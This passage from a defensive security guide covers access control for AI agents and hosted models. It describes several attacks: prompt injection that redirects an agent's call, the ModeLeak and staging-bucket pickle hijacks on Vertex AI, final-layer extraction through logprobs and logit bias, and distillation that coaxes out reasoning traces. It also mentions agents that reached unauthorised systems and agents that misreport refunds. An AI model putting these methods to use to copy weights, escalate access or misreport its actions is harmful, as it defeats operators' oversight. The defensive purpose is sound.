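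Progent breaks this rule on purpose. Its model-written rules did not reduce the number of tasks agents completed in Sharma and colleagues' test, and the solver keeps injected text from expanding them without approval. But the solver can only compare new rules with old ones, so if the first set was too loose, as with the rent payment, every later set may be too, and nobody has to approve it. The defences were also not fully consistent, giving the same verdict on between 91% and 98% of calls when Sharma and colleagues repeated identical tests. A company could let a model draft rules and have a person review them before use, although Mellafe Zuvic's requirement would exclude even that.

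Other designs have a model judge every call. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the judging model the user's request and the proposed values, each labelled as coming from the user, a tool or the agent's model. This design can handle requests that a fixed list can't cover in advance, such as paying whoever an invoice names. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) instead keeps models out of the decision, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer. For payments, that predictability is worth the extra work, because an auditor can test the policy and an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing the request. A judging model is better suited to calls that no rule covers, where the alternative is to allow them all.

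### When to ask a person

Some calls depend on facts that no policy contains. Ji and colleagues describe a homeowner who asks her agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker adds text containing his own ID to the message. The agent runs under CaMeL, which fixes the correct sequence of steps before the agent reads anything, but the attacker still gets access. A list of permitted visitors would not help, because the daughter is not yet on it. The owner could catch the mistake if the agent showed her whose ID it was about to use, rather than just the number.

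People are a poor check on frequent requests. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. For one simulated user, asking about each operation separately required four times as many confirmations. Some users will choose "always allow" to avoid the prompts, which makes a hurried decision permanent. *Agentao* (2026), which can allow a call, refuse it or ask the user, limits the damage by applying fixed prohibitions before the user's own rules.

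*Before the Tool Call* likewise has escalation as a third outcome, besides allowing and refusing. The shop could allow refunds to the original card, refuse refunds to unknown cards, and escalate to Carla only those where the customer says the original card has expired. She can then phone the customer, which neither the agent nor the policy can do reliably.

An approval should cover exactly what the person saw. The defence in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) ties each approval to a hash of the complete call, so changing any value in the call invalidates the approval. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a refund of 40 and send one for 400. Agenra also bars the agent from issuing approvals.

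## Protecting model weights and endpoints

Per-call checks control what an agent does with its tools, but somebody who copies the model or steals its key can use the model without going through the agent. Suppose the shop has fine-tuned a model on years of support tickets. It stores the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, in ordinary files, and runs the model behind an *endpoint*, an address that accepts prompts and returns answers. Access control has to cover both the files and the endpoint.

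### Seven permissions on one model

A role with a name like "model developer" may combine several permissions that allow very different kinds of harm.

| Permission | What its holder can do | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Invoke | Send prompts and receive answers | Run up the owner's bill, or collect answers to train a copy |
| See detailed outputs | Also receive the probabilities behind each word | Work out facts about the model's internals |
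| Fine-tune | Train a new version or adapter | Weaken the model's refusals, or run training code that copies data |
| Deploy | Start a model on the platform's machines | Run code that comes packaged with the model |
| Replace | Put another version or other settings behind an existing endpoint | Change everyone's answers, or switch off a content filter |
| Export | Copy the model out with the platform's own function | Take the weights |
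| Read the storage | Open the files that hold the weights | Take the weights without the export function |

Two of these permissions, fine-tune and replace, can change a model's safety settings. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals that the model learned in training. Content filters and standing instructions are often part of the endpoint's configuration, so someone with the replace permission can remove them without changing the weights. Giving the two permissions to different people helps, because someone who can fine-tune but not replace can produce an unsafe version but can't deploy it to customers.

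### Stolen usage

Thieves sell access to models, although permission to invoke one looks like the least dangerous permission. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described attackers who stole cloud credentials from a vulnerable web system and used them to target ten hosted model services. They intended to sell access to other criminals while the account's owner paid, a crime now known as *LLMjacking*. Business Standard (2026) reported a case in August 2026 in which the attacker used several models in several regions and sent small requests to check that the service was still available. The victim may have to pay for every successful request, although the report behind the article gives no final bill.

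A stolen key can also make its owner look like an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who obtained a company's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

The shop can limit the damage by letting its application invoke only one model in one region. It can also cap spending. With a limit of 200 dollars a day, three weeks of misuse would cost at most 4,200 dollars. However, a thief who uses up the day's allowance also cuts off the shop's customers, so an alert should trigger well before spending reaches the limit.

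### Copying the files or the answers

*Model exfiltration* means copying the stored weights. *Query-based extraction* means rebuilding part of a model, or an approximation of it, from its answers.

A thief with the weights and the software to run them has the exact model, and can use it without limits and retrain it to remove its refusals. A thief who has only the model's answers usually gets less, but can use them to train another model to respond similarly. This is called *distillation*, and it is a normal technique when a company applies it to its own models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) distinguishes copies that perform as well as the original on some kind of task from copies that match its output on every input. Distillation normally aims for the first kind.

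Roles can directly prevent exfiltration of model weights because few people need to read them. Customers and applications need only the model's answers, so the operator can deny them access to the weight files without affecting their work. Query-based extraction, however, relies on permission to query the model, which customers need. Access control can limit who queries the model, how often, and how much detail it returns, but not what people do with the answers.

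### ModeLeak

Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, shows how two seemingly modest permissions could expose a company's data and models on Vertex AI. Unit 42 tested both attacks in its own environment. Google has since fixed these vulnerabilities, as SC Media also reported.

The first attack required only permission to create a *custom job*, which runs a customer's own code to train or adjust a model. The job ran under Google's Custom Code Service Agent, and the researchers' code obtained that account's credentials. Those credentials let the researchers read, create and delete storage buckets across the project and read every BigQuery table. A conventional access review would have shown only that the user could train models. The access map needs a run-code-as edge to the job's account from everyone who can create custom jobs.

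The account remained dangerous after this attack was fixed, since Shparaga and Hasson's Ray attack later used it. An operator who allows custom jobs should run them under a separate account that can read only the training data and write only the results.

The second attack began with a model that an attacker had altered. A model on Vertex AI can specify a container image, which supplies the software that loads the model and answers requests. Unit 42 changed this image so that deploying the model gave the researchers control of the serving environment. An attacker could publish such a model and wait for a data scientist to import it, without having any permissions in the victim's project. Once somebody deployed it, the attack went like this:

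1. The code obtained the permissions of *custom-online-prediction*, a service account in a Google tenant project.
2. This account could list the clusters that ran the customer's models and see the other deployments.
3. It could download the container images of those deployments.
4. It could also copy the storage buckets that held the deployed models, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models.

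The researchers tried to create, change and delete objects in the cluster but could not, because the account had read-only permissions. Read access was still enough to copy a model. An auditor who ranks permissions by the changes they allow would underestimate the risk this account poses.

Unit 42 warns that an attacker could use a malicious model to steal every model in a project, but its researchers showed access only to models deployed to an endpoint. Models that were only in the platform's model registry may have been safe. The researchers reported copying adapters, but not the large models that the adapters modify. An adapter can't answer questions without its base model, but a thief can download that model if it is open-weight.

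### Why the disabled export button did not help

Google's console let customers export some machine-learning models, but greyed out the export function for a fine-tuned language model. The serving software needs the model's adapter, the weights added by fine-tuning, to answer requests, so the platform kept a copy in storage that the serving account could read. The storage service checked only whether the account had permission to read the file, so the account could copy the adapter even with export greyed out. An administrator looking at the console could easily have concluded, wrongly, that nobody could take the adapter off the platform.

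Let *L(m)* be the set of places that hold a copy of the weights of model *m*. A principal *x*, with effective permissions *E(x)*, can copy the model if

$$\text{export}(m) \in E(x) \quad\text{or}\quad \text{read}(\ell) \in E(x) \;\text{ for some } \ell \in L(m).$$

Disabling export removes only the first possibility. Copies of the shop's model might still exist in six places that need protection: the registry's storage, the bucket used for uploads, the serving storage, a backup, a data scientist's notebook, and the *checkpoints* saved during training.

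An auditor can find the copies of a model's weights by following the model from training to deployment and noting every program that writes them. Customers can't set permissions inside Google's tenant project, so they must rely on Google to protect the copy there. They can still control who may deploy another model in the same project.

### The model-upload hijack

On 16 June 2026, Unit 42 published a way to run code in the serving environment without access to the victim's project. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) explains that he found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the Vertex AI software development kit (SDK) for Python, the library developers use to work with the platform.

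When a developer uploads a model from a computer, the library first copies the files to a *staging bucket*. If the developer didn't name one, the affected versions built a name from the project's identifier and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the identifier could create that bucket first. The library checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it uploaded the model to the attacker's bucket.

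The attacker would already have the weights. The victim's roles could not prevent this, because the developer was allowed to upload a model and the attacker had opened the bucket to any signed-in Google Cloud user.

The attacker could then replace the model. In Hadad's test, a program swapped the file about 1.4 seconds after the upload, and Google's service read the replacement a second later. The file used *pickle*, a Python format that can run code when loaded, so the attacker's code ran when the victim deployed the model. Scanning the model before the upload would not have revealed the change.

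The code again ran as custom-online-prediction, the account from ModeLeak. In Hadad's tests, the account could read weights from other deployments in the same tenant project, including one complete model. It could also list the names of the customer's BigQuery datasets and tables. Google's earlier fix had evidently not limited this account's access permanently.

Google fixed the upload in two steps. Version 1.144.0, released on 31 March 2026, added a random part to the bucket's name, and version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added a check of who owns the bucket. Developers should use 1.148.0 or later and specify a staging bucket that their company owns. Releases between 1.140.0 and 1.144.0 came out before the first fix, so it is safest to treat them as affected too. The deployment pipeline and notebooks may have their own copies of the library, which also need the update. Neither fix reduces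 what the serving account can read.

### One layer from a model's answers

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that a model's answers can reveal some of its exact internal numbers. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final layer of two of its small models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 dollars.

A language model's final layer turns *h* internal numbers into a score for each *token*, a word or part of a word, in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. If the matrix *W* is the final layer and *H* contains the internal numbers for many prompts, the scores for those prompts are

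$$Q = WH, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h.$$

The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. It grows as an attacker collects answers to more prompts, then stops at *h*, the width of the layer, so the attacker learns the width. In an open model with a width of 2,048, the rank stopped growing after about 2,048 prompts. A standard decomposition of *Q* then gives *W* up to an unknown *h* by *h* matrix.

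OpenAI's service did not return all the scores, but two of its options together revealed them. One returned *logprobs*, the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. The other, *logit bias*, let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By raising the scores of different tokens in turn, the researchers could bring every token into the top five.

Carlini and colleagues also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 and estimated that recovering the final layer of one would cost up to $2,000, though they did not carry out that attack. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they report that OpenAI and Google responded by limiting requests that use both options. This makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out. According to the researchers, having both options makes the attack about ten times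 cheaper, so without the combination the $2,000 estimate would rise to roughly $20,000. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, and its models were not vulnerable.

The method recovers only the model's final layer. The researchers see no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers, because the calculations before the final layer aren't linear, and they know of no immediate practical harm from losing the final layer. The method is therefore a minor threat to the shop's model compared with a readable storage bucket.

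Detailed outputs can still reveal more than a provider intends. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 logprobs from a single call are enough to identify the number format a model uses for its calculations. For example, GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one. Learning the format is far from stealing the weights, but the services allowed the outputs that revealed it.

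The support application only needs text, so the shop loses nothing by withholding logprobs and logit bias from it. Removing logit bias for other users would affect developers who use it to restrict a model's output to certain words. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses and prevent their attack.

### Copying through thousands of accounts

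Distillation needs only a model's ordinary answers, and AI developers reported very large campaigns in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's September report put Alibaba's total between May and July at over 151 million.

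OpenAI made similar complaints in a letter to a US House committee, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, which also notes that others have accused the American developers of using data without permission. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusations against Chinese firms in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China rejects them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

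Outsiders can't check the attributions, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Operators can still learn from how the accounts behaved without settling who was responsible.

The accounts in the February report averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or at most about 860 per account. With a daily limit of 100 exchanges per account, the operators would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep up that volume. That is an obstacle, but one proxy network in the February report already ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The limit would also block many honest developers, whose agents can make hundreds of calls a day.

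Banning accounts has a similar effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Stricter identity checks, which Anthropic has introduced for educational, research and start-up accounts, make replacement accounts more expensive. But they don't stop people who use a real customer's stolen key or buy conversation logs from legitimate accounts. Tom's Hardware describes buying logs as a practice that is hard to halt entirely.

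Withholding details is also less effective when the model can write them into its answer. Reasoning traces, the steps a model works through before it answers, are especially useful for training another model, and Anthropic tries to prevent their extraction. The Alibaba campaign added a fixed instruction to each request so that Claude would write its reasoning in the answer. In another case, a company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the company used those that worked in a larger campaign.

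The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for patterns across accounts, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and sharing the findings with other providers. They also suggest subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. That seems risky for a company like the shop, because a customer it wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that the accused companies test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

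The shop can protect its support chat more simply by requiring customers to sign in, limiting questions per customer instead of per connection, and returning only text. A determined competitor could still collect enough answers to imitate the model's style. The shop should therefore keep anything it wouldn't tell a customer out of the training data.

### Roles for the shop's model

The shop can divide the permissions among four roles and keep development and production in separate projects. In the first draft below, "development" means the role has the permission only in the development project.

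| Permission | Data scientist | Deployment pipeline | Application | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoke | development | test requests | yes, with a quota | no |
| See detailed outputs | development | no | no | no |
| Fine-tune | development | no | no | no |
| Deploy | development | approved models | no | no |
| Replace | development | after a second person approves | no | no |
| Export | no | no | no | no |
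| Read stored weights | development | approved models | no | no |
| Read settings, permissions and usage records | development | no | no | yes |

Nobody has the export permission, but several people could still copy the production model.

A data scientist who fine-tunes a model with his own code can copy its weights, because the code has to load them and any code that can load them can copy them. No role can allow loading but block copying. The organization could use a managed tuning service, which takes his examples and runs the training without showing him the weights. Otherwise, his code should run on machines with no outgoing connections, and somebody should check anything taken off them.

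He also prepares the models that the pipeline deploys. Any code in a model will run under the production serving account, even though he can't deploy anything there according to the table. The second person must therefore review the software packaged with the model as well as the model's test results. Where the platform allows it, each serving account should be able to read only its own model.

The pipeline can read approved weights, so anyone who can edit its script can make it send those weights elsewhere. Changes to the script need the same second approval as changes to the support agent's code. An even safer arrangement is one where the pipeline only specifies which file the platform should deploy, and the serving account reads that file. The shop can then remove the pipeline's permission to read weights.

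The application is only permitted to invoke the model, but it may log every prompt and answer. Anyone who can read that log can use it as training data for distillation, without needing thousands of accounts to collect it. The auditor should therefore see who used the model, when and how much, but not the text of the conversations. If an investigation requires the text, someone other than the auditor can grant access to the relevant part.

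Auditors often receive a general read-only role for the whole project. If that role lets them open files in storage, they can download the model. A custom role can let them list the files and inspect the permissions without opening anything.

The shop should also look for permissions outside the table that could be used to read the weights, such as changing a bucket's access policy, creating a key for the pipeline's account, or restoring a backup into another project. To check the finished roles, the auditor can compute *E(x)* for every principal and test it against each location in *L(m)*. The test should include people who hold two roles. In a small company, the data scientist may also approve deployments, so he would be reviewing his own code.

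### Separate projects, keys and storage

In both ModeLeak and the upload hijack, the serving account could read other deployments in the same tenant project. Keeping valuable models in separate customer projects should limit what one malicious deployment can reach. For example, if a company splits 12 models evenly across three projects instead of keeping them all in one, a malicious model could expose three others rather than 11.

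Every project needs its own roles and reviews, so 12 projects may be too much work. The company could give its two most valuable models a project each and keep the other ten in one shared project. Unit 42 recommends separating development and testing from production, and letting very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones. A model from a public repository should first run in a test project with nothing worth stealing.

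Encrypting each valuable model with a separate key can add a second permission check on some platforms. On AWS, someone who reads a file encrypted with a customer-managed key also needs permission to use the key. Google's storage service normally decrypts the file for anyone who has permission to read it, so a separate key there doesn't stop a reader with too many permissions. The company can still disable the key to make all the files encrypted with it unreadable, except for copies that somebody has already decrypted and taken.

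Production weights also need their own bucket, because people often get access to a shared bucket for unrelated reasons. Only the serving account should be able to read it, and only the pipeline should be able to write to it. Staging can also have a separate bucket, with a rule that deletes uploads after a day. Old checkpoints and notebook copies need the same protection, since a checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as good as the finished model.

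## Testing, monitoring and withdrawing access

After narrowing the roles, filters and scopes, an operator has to test whether they work. Ordinary tests check whether an agent can do its job, but security tests consist mostly of requests the system should refuse. The tester makes each request directly under a test user's own login, then through the agent, and checks whether the results differ where the permission graph suggests they will.

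### A matrix of 48 tests

This example tests four roles at the shop: the customer who bought the lamp, a support clerk, a supervisor and a developer. Trying six actions under each role, both directly and through the agent, takes 4 × 6 × 2 = 48 tests. The table shows the results the shop wants in a session about the lamp complaint, with the direct result first and the agent result second. Only supervisors may issue refunds here, and only to the card used for the purchase.

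| Action | Customer | Clerk | Supervisor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the lamp ticket | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no |
| Read the lamp customer's record | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no |
| Read another customer's record | no / no | yes / no | yes / no | no / no |
| Refund 40 to the card that paid | no / no | no / no | yes / yes | no / no |
| Refund 40 to another card | no / no | no / no | no / no | no / no |
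| Read the agent's error log | no / no | no / no | no / no | yes / no |

Of the 48 tests, 31 should end in a refusal. In three cells, the person may do something the agent may not do for them. The clerk and the supervisor can open any customer's record, but the task policy limits the agent to one customer. The agent also has no tool for reading its own error log.

The tests need invented customers, the payment provider's test mode, and a separate account for each role, with no other roles assigned to it. Every test should start with a new session and an empty agent memory, or a record from one test may appear in the next.

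The tester should use the database or payment service's records to determine the test result, because the agent's answer can be wrong. The agent may write that it can't show data that the database has already returned, or report a refund that never happened.

A refusal on the agent route can mean either that the model declined to propose the call or that a check blocked it. Only the check is access control, so the tester should also send each forbidden call straight to the runtime's check, as if the model had proposed it. Sharma and colleagues tested defences on such calls in Ajar.

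The matrix covers people who instruct the agent, but not people who can change its code or obtain its credentials, so those kinds of access need separate tests. For example, a tester can use the developer's test account to try to install a new version of the agent without a second person's approval, or to create a new key for the agent's service account.

### Three failures and their repairs

If the payment service rejects a clerk's direct request for a refund but the agent gets the refund for her, the agent is a confused deputy. The payment log will probably show the agent's service account instead of the clerk. The fix is to send the request under the clerk's identity or to check her permissions before the tool runs.

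Now suppose the supervisor can refund the lamp to another card both through the agent and directly. The fault is in the payment service, not the agent, because the service lets anyone with the refund permission send the refund to the wrong card. A check in the agent's runtime would leave the direct route open, so the shop should put the check in the payment service.

In the last case, the supervisor can issue the correct refund directly, but the agent can't issue it for her. Nobody has gained a permission, but the refund tool may be broken for everyone. If it is, the clerk's request through the agent will also fail, and the tester will record a pass without having tested the clerk's rights. After repairing the tool, the tester has to repeat every refund test on the agent route.

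### How many runs are enough

Direct requests and calls that the tester sends straight to the check pass through ordinary code. With the same settings they should give the same result every time, so one run of each is enough. But a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If the agent wrongly carries out a request in one run out of ten, a single test will miss the problem 90% of the time.

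Let *p* be the chance that a forbidden request succeeds in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Runs needed with no failure |
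|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The matrix has 17 refusals on the agent route, so a bound of 1% on each takes 5,083 runs. The shop could cut the total to 2,683 by running the seven forbidden refunds 299 times each and the other ten requests 59 times each. The 95% confidence applies to each request separately. To be 95% confident that all 17 rates are below 1%, the tester needs about 580 clean runs of each request.

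Adding the cells together bounds only the average failure rate over the 17 requests. Eighteen clean runs of each request make 306 runs, which is enough for the table's third row if counted together, but any one request could still have a failure rate of 15%.

A bound of 1% may also be too loose. If staff make 200 such requests a day and 1% succeed, that is two a day. The bound also doesn't cover wordings that the tester didn't try. The tester should vary the wording, include requests hidden in tickets, and repeat the runs whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

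Statistics matter only while no test run has broken the access rules. One successful refund by the clerk proves that the payment service accepts refund requests from the clerk, and the shop should fix this without waiting to learn how often it happens.

### What the logs must record

When a test fails, or a real user gets something she shouldn't have, an investigator must reconstruct the chain from the person to the final action. In the earlier example, Carla asked an orchestrator to categorise tickets, and the request reached a record agent through a triage agent. The log entry for the last step needs at least five fields.

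| Field | Example | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Original requester | Carla, from her login session | the application |
| Agent | the record agent and its version, called by the triage agent | the runtime |
| Credential used | the token's identifier, subject, scope and expiry time | the ticket system |
| Action with its values | set the category of ticket 2041 to "refund" | the ticket system |
| Policy decision | allowed, with the rule and the policy version | the policy check |

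The fields come from several programs, so each request needs one identifier that every program copies into its log entries. Without it, the investigator has to match entries by time, which becomes guesswork when an agent handles many tickets at once under a shared service account.

No field in the log should come from the model's output, because an injected instruction could make the model name someone else as the requester. The log should also hold an identifier for the token instead of the token itself, so that people who can read the log can't use the token.

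The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a similar list and adds the environment and the set of policies in force there. The environment helps an investigator tell a test from a real attack. The policy version matters because the rule may have changed by the time somebody asks why the system allowed the call.

An entry with all five fields may still not show who wrote the instruction that led to the call. If a customer had injected an instruction into ticket 2041, the entry would correctly name Carla as the requester but would not mention the customer. The runtime should therefore also record which documents and tool results the model had read before it proposed the call.

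Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) also recommends that investigators know how the agent interpreted its instructions. This is harder to record, because a model's explanation of a call may not match what led to it. The model's input and the calls it made are more reliable evidence.

The log needs to record refused requests as well as successful ones, and it needs to be stored where the agent's account can't change it. Someone who takes over an agent that can delete log entries can remove the traces of what they did.

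### Signals of escalation and their false alarms

AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their own agents had reached systems the agents were not authorised to access, so escalation does not require an outside attacker. Monitoring must therefore check for unusual use of permissions whether or not anyone is attacking, although every useful signal also has innocent causes.

| Signal | Possible escalation | Common false alarm |
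|---|---|---|
| An agent's token arrives from an unfamiliar address or program | Somebody copied the token | The provider moved the agent, or a software update changed the program's name |
| An agent opens a data store for the first time | Somebody is using an excess permission | The agent has a new task, or one that runs once a year |
| An agent reads far more records than usual | Somebody is copying data | An indexing program is rebuilding its index |
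| Many refusals, then a success | Somebody is searching for a gap | A new tool lacked a permission, and an administrator added it |
| An agent creates a key or assigns a role | Somebody wants access that will last | A planned installation needs the new account |
| An agent acts without a matching user request | Somebody is calling its tools directly | A scheduled job is running |

The first signal can't detect an injected instruction or altered tool code, because the agent still uses its token from its usual place. The agent's first access to a store reveals both, unless the agent has already used that store for its job.

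Even a low false alarm rate can overwhelm a security team. If the shop's agents make 20,000 calls a day and a signal wrongly flags 0.5% of them, the team has to review 100 false alarms a day. Requiring a second signal that appears in 2% of ordinary calls would cut that to two if the signals are independent, but it would also miss any attack that triggers only one of them. The shop could combine weak signals for calls that read data and investigate every unexpected role assignment or new key without requiring a second signal, since these changes should be rare and match planned ones.

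A decoy produces fewer false alarms. The shop can store an invented customer record that no task needs and raise an alarm whenever an agent reads it. Backup and indexing programs will read it too, so the alarm has to exclude their accounts.

### How many organisations can trace their agents

The most quoted figures on tracing come from *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation that promotes security practices for cloud computing. The survey received 285 responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing identities, including those of agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

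In the survey, 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace an agent's actions "to a human or system" in all their environments. Another 46% said they could in some environments, 9% said they could not at all, and 16% were unsure. Strata describes the 28% as able to trace actions to "a human sponsor", which is a stricter condition. An organisation that can trace a refund only to a scheduled program could still answer yes to the survey's question, so the share that can always find a responsible person may be lower.

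Even if the sample were random, the 28% would have a margin of error of about five points either way, and it is unclear how representative this online survey was. A later survey shows how much the wording matters. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on 228 responses that the Cloud Security Alliance collected in January 2026, with funding from Aembit, another seller of access management for agents. In that survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, but only 25% agreed strongly, which is close to the 28% in the earlier survey.

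Help Net Security's *AI agents behave like users, but don't follow the same rules* says the original survey found runtime enforcement controls to be inconsistent. Baron reports that 32% of respondents used runtime checks or validations for sensitive agent actions. More relied on policy-based restrictions (59%) or human approval (53%), and respondents could choose several answers. Runtime enforcement may be more common than the 32% suggests, because a policy-based restriction can also block a call before it runs.

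SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* covers a different survey with a clearer question. That survey found that 34.2% of organisations check an agent's authorisation when the agent attempts an action, while the rest rely on periodic reviews or standing permissions. Both surveys produced figures near a third, which makes it plausible that most organisations lack such checks, although neither survey tested the organisations' systems.

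### The stolen Drift tokens

In August 2025, attackers used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to take data from many companies. The companies had connected Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where they keep customer and sales records.

According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that the attackers had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens that connected the Drift chatbot to customers' services. The tokens gave them access to those services, so they didn't have to trick the chatbot or break into Salesforce.

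According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the attackers then exported large amounts of data from Salesforce, including user details and support cases, from 8 August until at least 18 August. They searched this data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's analysts concluded that the attackers' main aim was to collect such credentials.

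The attackers moved laterally from Salesloft, a chatbot supplier, into its customers' Salesforce data, and may have gone from there into the customers' cloud accounts. Larsen and colleagues document the first step and the search for credentials, and advise each victim to check whether anyone used the credentials the attackers found. An access map would have needed a credential edge from Salesloft to the customer's Salesforce data, and further edges from that data to every system whose password someone had pasted into a support case.

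On 9 August, the attackers also used tokens for Drift Email to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts connected to Drift, and not the rest of each company's mail, which shows the value of limiting a grant to single accounts.

Google's team told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", but the attackers may not have taken data from all of them.

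Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access tokens and *refresh tokens* on 20 August. A refresh token lets a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. The revocation came 12 days after the first known use and two days after the last activity dated in the report, so it ended the access but was too late to protect much of the data. Salesforce also removed Drift from its marketplace.

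The earlier revocation also didn't cover every stolen token. Salesloft had indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the email tokens had been stolen. Google revoked those tokens and switched off the connection between Drift and Workspace. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised.

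The attackers deleted the jobs that had run their queries, but the logs remained, and customers could search them for the IP addresses and program names in Google's report. Two of the four program names belong to common Python libraries, so searching for those alone would also flag harmless scripts. Larsen and colleagues suggest examining the activity of Drift's user account in Salesforce, where an unfamiliar program should stand out more.

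### The order of containment

An operator who finds an escalation has five things to do, and doing them in the wrong order can undo the work.

1. *Stop the agent.* A running agent can request a new token as soon as somebody revokes the old one, for example from a cloud platform's metadata service. The operator should pause it, block automatic restarts, and save its memory and logs before deleting the machine.
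2. *Revoke its tokens.* Stopping the agent doesn't affect a token that somebody has copied. The operator has to revoke refresh tokens as well as access tokens, and any tokens that the agent exchanged them for. Some services accept an access token until it expires, so it may also be necessary to disable the agent's account at those services.
3. *Rotate the secrets it could read.* Rotation means issuing a new password or key and cancelling the old one. It has to follow revocation. If the shop changes a database password at 10:00 while a stolen token works until 10:40, the thief can simply read the new password.
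4. *Review what changed.* Look for new accounts, keys, role assignments and mail-forwarding rules, and for edits to the agent's code and memory. An account that the attacker created would survive the first three steps, as the new administrator in Costello's ServiceNow test would have. If the review finds one, the operator has to disable it and rotate whatever it could read.
5. *Restore the agent with narrower roles.* Restarting earlier could bring back altered code or a poisoned memory. The new role should leave out the permission behind the incident, and the test matrix should gain a row for it.

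In a case like Drift, the thief uses the stolen tokens from his own machines, so stopping the chatbot first would not block him. When an alarm is triggered by a token used from an unfamiliar location, the operator should revoke the token immediately and stop the agent within the same few minutes, in case the agent is the source of the leak.

The third step needs the access map to list every secret the agent could have read. Logs may show which ones it did read, but only if the logs are complete. After the Drift theft, Larsen and colleagues told customers to search their Salesforce records for passwords and keys, because support cases often contain secrets that no inventory lists. An operator with hundreds of secrets on the list should start with those that open other systems or can create more credentials.

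Many organisations have only part of this procedure. In Baron's survey, 49% said they would disable the agent's identity, 49% would revoke its session tokens, and 42% would shut down the machine it runs on. Another 21% relied on manual intervention alone, and 7% had no clear way to revoke access. Only 29% were very confident they could revoke access quickly.

In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 58% of respondents said that detecting and responding to an agent incident took five hours or longer. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that the survey had 445 responses and was sponsored by Zenity, which sells security software for agents. An organization can measure its own response time in a drill by starting a test agent, copying its token to another computer, and timing how long staff take from the first alarm until every service refuses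 that token.
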